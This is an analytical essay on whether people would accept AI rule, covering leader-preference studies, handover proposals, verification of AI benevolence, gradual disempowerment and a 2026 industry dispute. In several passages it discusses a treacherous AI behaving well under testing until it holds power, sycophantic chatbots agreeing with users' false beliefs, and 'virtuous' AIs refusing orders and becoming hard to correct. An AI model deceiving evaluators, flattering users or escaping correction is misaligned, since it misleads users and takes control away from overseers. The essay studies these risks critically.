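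In one of three studies, researchers asked 750 Americans on the day of the last 2016 presidential debate whether they would vote for Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton or neither. A separate group had rated Trump as more dominant and less prestigious than Clinton. People in areas with more poverty, unemployment and empty housing were more likely to choose Trump over Clinton, but they were also more likely to choose neither candidate, and this effect was nearly as large. Hardship may therefore have turned people against Clinton without making dominance more attractive.

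In the second study, 1,403 Americans described the kind of local leader they wanted. Those in struggling areas wanted somewhat more dominance and less prestige. The third study used answers from 138,323 people in 69 countries to a question about having "a strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament and elections". Support was higher where unemployment had risen, and people's sense that they lacked control accounted for a small part of this link.

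The effects are very small. Adding economic hardship to a statistical model of the 2016 vote raises the share of variation it explains from 22.2 to 22.7 per cent. Political ideology matters much more. In a later part of the same international survey, people who feared losing their jobs or had gone without food were more likely to want a strong leader. They were also more likely to want experts to make decisions, so they may have wanted any leader who could fix things. In that analysis, feeling a lack of control did not reliably predict either preference.

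Ratings of dominance also depend on who gives them. In the group that rated the candidates, liberals tended to see Trump as dominant and Clinton as prestigious, and conservatives tended to see the reverse. Many of Trump's voters may therefore have chosen a man they respected rather than one they saw as a bully.

*Cross-cultural evidence that intergroup conflict heightens preferences for dominant leaders* (Laustsen, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 5,008 people in 25 countries. Participants saw pairs of faces, edited so that one looked more dominant, and chose which person should lead their country. They chose the more dominant face 42 per cent of the time when asked to imagine peace, 46 per cent when given neither scenario, and 54 per cent when asked to imagine war. Imagining war made a statistically significant difference in 19 of the 25 countries. Most of the samples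 were students or other people who were easy to recruit.

For *What traits do citizens value in leaders during war*, Laustsen, Mazepus and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,081 Ukrainians about two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. They asked half what leader they wanted now, and half what leader they would want once peace returned. On a scale from 0 to 1, people choosing a wartime leader rated competence 0.89, warmth 0.70 and dominance 0.53. Compared with those imagining peace, they wanted slightly more dominance and slightly less warmth, which narrowed the gap between the two by about 0.07. Even during the invasion, people valued warmth more than dominance. The competence score included "strong" and "trustworthy", so it did not measure ability alone.

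People who became angrier between the first survey and a second about a month later also came to want more dominance, but people who became more afraid did not. This doesn't fit Bertrand Russell's picture of people cringing before power, and the angrier people may instead have wanted somebody who would retaliate.

People expect a wartime leader to be harsh to the enemy and to protect his own people. Someone who votes for him may care a great deal about benevolence, but only towards their own side. Laustsen, Sheng and colleagues also cite research suggesting that dominant people gain only limited authority unless they benefit their group in some way.

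An AI that replaced humanity would put humans in the enemy's position, so wanting a tough president doesn't show that someone is willing to be replaced. It may help explain, though, why a frightened person, such as the AI lab employee Ruxandra Teslo described, would accept an AI as ruler.

### Does power make people look kind?

Having power over people could also affect how they judge whoever holds it. In *More Than Fair* (2011), the psychologists Jojanneke van der Toorn, Tom Tyler and John Jost argued that people who depend on an authority come to see it as more legitimate, and that fair treatment and good results do not fully explain this.

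Suppose a tenant can't afford to move. If she decides that her landlord is greedy and unjust, she has to live with that thought every day and can do nothing about it. It is more comfortable to decide that he is strict but fair. She may sincerely believe this, though his behaviour has not changed. A pollster would record his fairness as the reason she approves of him, but she sees him as fair because she depends on him.

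Cheng and colleagues may have found evidence of this in their Moon experiment. Group members tended to like the people they considered influential, with a correlation of 0.45. But outside observers' ratings of how likable the students were had almost no relationship with influence. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the members had partly talked themselves into liking the influential members because, unlike the observers, they had to live with the hierarchy.

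This is weak evidence, because the members had to live with the hierarchy for only 20 minutes and a good general impression of somebody could raise both ratings. They also showed no special liking for the people whose private rankings ended up closest to the group's.

A larger test mostly failed to support a related idea, that powerlessness makes people defend the powerful. If it does, the poor should regard their society's institutions as more legitimate than the rich do. In 2013 the psychologist Mark Brandt checked this with survey data from more than 150,000 people, and mostly found either no difference or that the poor saw institutions as less legitimate. Depending on a particular landlord or teacher is different from being poor, so van der Toorn and colleagues could still be right, though revolutions show that dependence does not always lead to approval.

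Where this mechanism operates, it makes approval of a powerful AI hard to interpret. Suppose an AI takes over a country's economy and 80 per cent of people later call it benevolent. They might be right, but they might also be saying so because they can no longer live without it.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing all participants the same record of an AI's past loan decisions, then telling half of them that the AI would decide their own loan application and the other half that a human would. If the first half rated the AI as kinder, the difference would have to come from their dependence on it.

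### Do people think AI is warm?

People judge AI systems on warmth and competence too, as McKee, Bai and Fiske found in nine studies with 3,300 participants, published in 2023. Participants rated an AI as warmer when its goals matched human interests, and as more competent when it worked without human direction. These ratings predicted how willing participants were to cooperate with an AI in a game where each player could gain by betraying the other.

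This suggests that people do care what an AI is trying to do. Pauketat and colleagues found that autonomy made an AI seem more threatening, which suggests that the independence that makes an AI impressive can also make it unwelcome. In the model, an independent AI with goals of its own would fall into the group that people envy, those seen as able but cold.

But the participants in 2023 mostly learned about an AI's goals from the researchers. People who use a chatbot have to judge its intentions largely from how it talks, and a company can train it to talk warmly. In 2025 Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues trained five language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The warmer models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher and were more likely to agree with a user's false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad.

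Users may not mind chatbots that flatter them by taking their side. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested such chatbots in two experiments with 1,604 participants in all. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also trusted that chatbot more than a less flattering one and were more willing to use it again.

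In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of deference in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They searched for cases where relying on Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, such as when Claude wrote a whole message to a user's partner and the user seemed to send it word for word. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common in conversations about relationships. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this risk. However, only some users rate their conversations, and they do so before they can know how the advice turned out.

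These users were not choosing a ruler. They could close the window at any time, and most were probably just glad of the help. But a superintelligence that wanted power for its own purposes could also be charming, and people who judged its benevolence by its manner would be unable to distinguish it from a benevolent one.

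## Would a benevolent AI deserve to be put in charge?

Handing control to aligned AIs, or "handover", appeals to people who would welcome a powerful AI only if it is kind. Scott Alexander's October 2026 essay *Against Against Handover* distinguishes it from successionism. According to Parekh's summary in *AI* (2026), successionists want AIs to rule even if they override human interests, which almost everyone in AI safety opposes, whereas handoverists put human interests first but think that aligned AIs in control may serve those interests best. Alexander finds the handoverist view plausible.

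For Derek Shiller, AIs that succeed humans must have good lives of their own, whereas a handoverist would accept an AI ruler that feels nothing, as long as it treats humans well.

### From guardian to God

Alexander describes five versions of handover, which Parekh lists by name. If the names carry their usual meanings, each version would leave humans a different amount to decide:

| Version | What the name refers to | What humans would presumably still decide |
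|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | Turkey's army, which saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic | Ordinary politics, within limits that the AI enforces |
| President Claude | A head of government, with Anthropic's AI in the job | Elections and laws, if these still bind the president |
| Parliament of Angels | A legislature of benevolent AIs | Perhaps who sits in it |
| Night Watchman | The minimal state of libertarian theory, which only protects people from force and fraud | Nearly everything else |
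| God | An all-powerful and perfectly good ruler | Whatever the AI leaves to them |

Turkey's army overthrew the government in 1960 and again in 1980. Both times it later returned power to civilians, but under a new constitution drafted while it was in charge. A Kemalist AI could likewise allow elections and still decide which results were acceptable.

The Night Watchman would need enormous power, though it sounds mild. To stop everyone from building a doomsday weapon, it would have to watch every laboratory and be stronger than every army. People would be free under it because it chose to leave them alone.

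As Teslo reads him, Alexander seems to favour letting a godlike AI choose its own direction once people have satisfied themselves that it is fully aligned. He suggests prompting it with "please arrange the world as you see fit", and the decision to do so might be the last one certain to be made by humans.

Teslo finds few concrete accounts of how handover would work and considers "AI 2040", by prominent members of the AI safety community, the most concrete. Émile Torres summarizes the AIs in charge there as "virtuous", which means more than obedient. An obedient AI would arrest a president's opponents if he ordered it to, while a virtuous AI would refuse. But an AI that can refuse a bad order can also misjudge a good one and refuse it, so the trait that protects people from a tyrant would also make the AI harder to correct.

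### The case for handing over

If no AI rules, humans will probably rule with superintelligent tools, and humans have a poor record. For most of history, respectable people kept slaves and saw nothing wrong with it. The essay in Forethought's newsletter argues that AIs able to reflect on moral questions would be likelier than humans to answer them correctly, and less likely to make a horrendous moral error on a vast scale. This could hold even if the doctrine of moral convergence, that any sufficiently intelligent mind becomes good, is false, because builders could deliberately make AIs that care about moral questions. But a fair comparison is between the politicians people have and the AI that some company manages to build, rather than an ideal AI.

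A second argument draws an analogy with self-driving cars. According to Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, supporters say that once statistics show these cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, if at all. By the same logic, once AIs can demonstrably cure diseases and prevent disasters better than anyone else, refusing them control would be irrational and perhaps unethical.

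Safety is much easier to measure for self-driving cars than for an AI that governs. Americans drive about 80 million miles for every death on the road. If a fleet of self-driving cars covered three times that distance, 240 million miles, without a death, we could be 95 per cent confident that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Nobody can let an AI govern hundreds of separate worlds and count how many turn out badly. People also agree on what a fatal crash is but not on what a well-governed country is. An AI in charge of a country could also decide which goals to pursue, whereas the passenger in a self-driving car still chooses where to go.

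The third argument is that competition will force people to put AI in charge anyway. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* says that as AIs become more capable, it becomes uncompetitive and infeasible not to defer to them on more and more decisions. Suppose a company's AI proposes 10,000 decisions a day and a person needs five minutes to check each one. The company needs about 104 people working eight-hour days. A rival that checks one decision in a hundred needs about one person, and it wins unless the AI makes expensive mistakes. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a similar comment from an OpenAI employee who posts as roon, who says that an organisation ends up giving more of itself to AI whatever goal it starts with.

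Competition gives us good reason to expect AIs to gain power. But it would reward a cheap, fast AI whether or not it was kind, so gaining power this way is no evidence that an AI deserves it.

### Can anyone check that an AI is kind?

Alexander's version depends on people being satisfied that the AI is aligned, and Teslo asks how they could ever determine that. This is hard to determine because a treacherous AI has good reason to behave well until it is in charge.

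Suppose that, before any testing, there is an 80 per cent chance that a new AI is benevolent. A benevolent AI passes the tests 99 per cent of the time. A treacherous one that can tell what the testers want passes 90 per cent of the time. If the AI passes, the chance that it is benevolent rises only from 80 to 81 per cent. If a treacherous AI passed only 5 per cent of the time, a pass would raise the chance to 99 per cent. So the tests are of little use unless they measure something the AI can't fake. Researchers might one day read an AI's goals from its inner workings, but they can't do this reliably yet.

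AIs could do the checking instead. In Redwood Research's plan, they would do virtually all the work of building more capable and aligned successors. The LessWrong post *how might we safely pass the buck to ai* discusses a similar plan, and one reader asked how it could work if humans can't tell good arguments about alignment from bad ones. The reader imagined a foundation in 2020 that wanted an AI to say honestly whether the foundation's forecasts about AI were groundless and driven by social conformity. An AI trained entirely on the foundation's own writings would probably have learned the same mistakes.

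Errors could also build up. If each generation of AIs had a 99 per cent chance of passing on its values intact, the chance of those values surviving twenty generations would be only 82 per cent. A reader of the Forethought essay asked who would audit such AIs for drift in their values or for consensus between models, which the reader thought would be worse. AIs that had learned from the same texts could agree with one another and still be wrong.

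Redwood Research proposes deferring early, to AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires. Humans are more likely to understand such an AI than a godlike one. This is sensible, but it is an argument against starting with Alexander's fifth version.

Someone who favors handing power to an AI can point out that nobody can verify a human ruler's benevolence beforehand either. Voters have elected leaders who turned out to be dictators. But people know a good deal about how humans behave in power, and most elected leaders have to win another election to stay in office.

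### No second election

Democracy allows for mistakes by letting people choose again after a few years, but handing power to an AI might not. Suppose voters put an AI in charge for ten years, after which it must step down. A treacherous AI will ignore the deadline, while a benevolent AI that has governed well will respect it, though most people will probably want it to stay. So the deadline helps mainly when the AI means well but has misunderstood what people want.

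The AI might also go wrong much later. If the risk were one in a thousand each year, there would be a 63 per cent chance of it going wrong within a thousand years. Democracies fail far more often than that, but they can recover, as Spain did after Franco's death in 1975.

Handoverists can reply that human rule could be irreversible too. A dictator with superintelligent police might never lose power, and a war fought with superintelligent weapons might leave no survivors. This is their best answer, because it undermines the assumption that keeping humans in charge is the safe choice. Even so, a handover that people could undo, such as one to an AI president whom the courts could remove, would be a smaller gamble than giving an AI power that no one could take back.

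### Consent and self-government

Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover to AI, or where most of humanity would get to consent to the handover. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026), the blogger Jack Despain Zhou, who was expecting a daughter, writes, "I do not consent." Most Americans seem to agree with him, since 59 per cent of those in the Blue Rose survey rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI.

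The Forethought essay replies that the world is already on course to disenfranchise far more beings, and more seriously, because there may be huge numbers of digital minds without any rights. It adds that one promising way to hand over power is to give AIs basic political rights. If AIs can suffer, the essay raises a serious point about how humans should treat them. But humans can protect a group from cruelty without letting it govern, as they do with children.

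A handover of power to an AI could at least be put to a vote of the people who would live through it, unlike Shiller's plan, which would take generations. The vote would have to happen before a superintelligence existed, because a superintelligence could be more persuasive than any previous campaigner, and a majority in its favour might reflect only that persuasiveness.

Even a fair vote would not satisfy Zhou. He thinks every person, group and AI is a coalition of wills struggling for control, so nobody has a "coherent extrapolated volition" to give a machine. This is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for, roughly, what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Zhou concludes that perfect alignment is impossible and that no single power can be trusted with authority over everyone.

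The first of these conclusions is too weak to support Zhou's case, since people sensibly let surgeons operate on them even though no surgeon shares all of a patient's wishes. He is more convincing when he says that a permanent peace means "permanent losers", who are right to reject their own disempowerment. People who lose a vote on abortion or immigration can try again at the next election, but they could not if an AI settled the question for good.

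Handoverists can answer that a benevolent AI would know how much people value governing themselves and would let them do it. Zhou half hopes for this, writing that the machine might remember people's words and "hand the pen right back". But the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still not free, because the master could interfere at any time. On this view, even a Night Watchman that never interfered would be a master. People who care about self-government will find this objection decisive, though it will seem too abstract to anyone who cares only about how people's lives go.

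### Losing control without deciding to

Humans could also lose control without anyone handing it over. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and several colleagues named this "gradual disempowerment". They argue that companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AIs do all the work, that reason disappears. Something similar already happens in some states that live on oil revenue, where the government doesn't need its citizens' taxes and so has less reason to listen to them. Losses of economic and political influence also reinforce each other. A company with no employees can spend its profits on lobbying, and politicians who depend on its money are unlikely to protect jobs.

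*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears a related loss. He says that in five, ten or twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore", because finance, politics and science will have grown beyond their understanding. People would still vote, but on questions they could not understand.

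Small steps in this direction are easy to find. Zhou describes realising during a presentation that Claude had written every slide. Anthropic said that Claude had already written more than 90 per cent of its codebase in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). The speaker saved time and the company gained speed, but neither was trying to put AI in charge.

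Gradual disempowerment gives handoverists one of their better arguments. If people are losing control anyway, it might be better to give it deliberately to an AI tested for benevolence than to lose it to a collection of AIs that nobody chose for their kindness. Opponents can use the same facts to argue for slowing that loss. Mowshowitz says that Apollo Research, an AI safety group, wants the government to obtain reports on how far companies have automated AI development, which would at least show people how much control they had already lost.

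### Is there a stable alternative?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, opposes handover but thinks that most of its critics have nothing better to offer. He thinks every alternative he knows of, except not building superintelligent AI, is either worse or too unstable to last. He calls AI companies' approach "The Plan is No Plan". He says they know that people don't want handover, but they have no better solution and hope that somebody will work one out along the way.

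His main example is the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants humans to stay in control. Barak would use AIs to monitor other AIs, and would keep the aligned ones far enough ahead to stop misaligned ones from becoming powerful enough to endanger the world. Mowshowitz considers Barak's post excellent of its kind. But Barak says the plan will fail on the current path, because it would need a cap on the rate of progress and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

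OpenAI's leaders have since proposed something similar. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI laboratories to accept a shared ceiling on the intelligence of their systems, and to raise it only once the necessary safeguards are in place. If the ceiling holds, it is an alternative to handover. Any laboratory that secretly exceeded it could gain a large advantage, so the laboratories would need a way to check on one another.

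Parekh would rather have billions of AIs working for eight billion people than one or two in charge. This would avoid a single ruler, but people could still gradually lose power to billions of AIs that did all the work.

A ban on superintelligence, the exception Mowshowitz prefers, has the same weakness as the plans he criticises, since it fails if one country or company breaks it. But it may be easier to enforce than a cap. Inspectors can look for very large data centres, which use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. To enforce a cap, they would also have to measure how intelligent each new AI was and judge whether its safeguards were good enough.

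### The quarrel of November 2026

The argument became a public dispute between companies in the autumn of 2026. In a lecture at Harvard in October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, urged his audience to reject a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people in the industry shared this view because they thought the outcome was inevitable, not because they thought it was good. OpenAI published the lecture on November 18 as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were his own. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, denied that such a consensus existed and disavowed the view.

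On November 25 Mills reported in Axios a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills cited people familiar with internal discussions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that chief executive Dario Amodei had often advocated human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

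Mills contrasted this with statements from two executives at rival companies, neither of whom named Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman had said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and elsewhere that month called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

She also listed remarks that Amodei had made over the years:

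- In "life-critical, safety-critical cases", society will really want to turn decisions over to AI.
- Democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first.
- AIs may come to lead scientific research and give orders to humans.
- In one possible future economy, AIs would distribute resources according to what they thought it made sense to reward in people, perhaps on principles derived from human values.

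Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Mills mentioned an old company slide that came out in a lawsuit and described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

Amodei replied the same day. He wrote that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI, and that it was absurd to suggest he did. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He accused Axios of blurring the difference between letting an AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control for commercial and political advantage while building much the same products. Axios stood by its story. The Straits Times noted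 that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks.

His distinction explains some of those remarks better than others. Driving and drug design are clearly tasks. An autonomous weapon also performs a task, but one that may include deciding whom to kill. Deciding who gets what in an economy is a large part of what governments do, so an AI that did it would be governing by any ordinary standard, though Amodei raised that economy only as a possibility. The distinction also weakens as tasks add up. If AIs draft a country's budget, assess its taxes and run its hospitals, each is completing a task, but together they may leave the elected minister little to decide.

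Ten days later, Connor Williams argued in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026) that it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from much more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Williams adds that the view is mainstream in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by careful calculation and has been influential at the company. Parekh says that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown spoke of expecting a "handoff" in a 2025 interview, and that Amodei once named Iain M. Banks's "Culture" novels, in which benevolent AIs called Minds look after humans, as the closest picture of a good future.

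Mowshowitz disagreed with Williams about Amodei. He found Amodei's denial consistent with everything else Amodei had said in public, and doubted that the 2023 slide had full approval or reflected Amodei's own words. He also thought the Axios framing was uncharitable, since anyone who asks an AI to write software is already letting it make some decisions.

The evidence supports Mills's claim about some employees better than it supports Williams's claim about Amodei. A chief executive can disagree with his co-founder, and someone who enjoys the Culture novels may like the comfort they depict more than the government. Everyone in the dispute also had something to gain, since Anthropic had sold shares to the public the week before and OpenAI and Meta compete with it. But a company could bring about a handover without believing in it. Amodei's sincerity therefore wouldn't settle Mowshowitz's question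 of whether the plans of Anthropic and the other laboratories are functionally similar to one in which their AIs take over for the right reasons.

In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely argues that trying to replace people with machines is incompatible with a truly democratic approach, because nobody voted for it or would if they had the chance. This objection applies to OpenAI and Meta as much as to Anthropic.

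### Does a third of the AI safety community want this?

Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the laboratories holds some version of handoverism, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside the laboratories. The estimate seems to rest on her conversations in San Francisco, where she had moved only three weeks before she published her essay. The people she met in those weeks, like Andrew Critch's colleagues, were not a random sample. Even a random sample of 50 people would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way, and reducing that to 5 points would take about 350 people.

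The phrase "some version" also covers a range of attitudes. Parekh says that the people Teslo describes include some who welcome a benevolent superintelligence and others who are resigned to one because they fear something worse. Williams cites the estimate as the share of the community that "supports" handover, which is a stronger claim. A person who expects an AI to rule and dreads it would count towards Ball's silent consensus, but would not support handover in Alexander's sense. Teslo told the *New York Times* that some people in the industry want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own, which hardly suggests enthusiasm.

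Her estimate is still a useful sign that the view isn't limited to a few eccentrics. By contrast, successionism doesn't seem common to her, although she has overheard people say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them.

### When a kind ruler leads to succession

Handing power to a benevolent AI could still end with AIs replacing humans, as successionists want. This could happen, for example, if the AI's benevolence doesn't favor humans. Alexander's handoverists put human interests first, so they need an AI that is partial to humans. The AIs in the Forethought essay are supposed to find the right answers to moral questions, whatever those are. If such an AI counted every being's welfare equally, it might agree with Shiller that humans use resources that could support better lives. Leaving humans the Earth would barely reduce total welfare,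 but an AI that cared only about the total would not do it. People who hand power to a perfectly impartial AI are therefore trusting it not to decide that humans should be replaced.

An AI that cared only about humans could reach the same result slowly. Suppose it keeps everyone healthy and amused, and people come to feel that children are not worth the trouble of raising. If each couple has one child on average, every generation is half the size of the one before. A population of eight billion would fall to one person after 33 generations, or about a thousand years. The AI could preserve humanity only by interfering with people's decisions about having children, and many of the people who had put it in charge would not call that benevolent.
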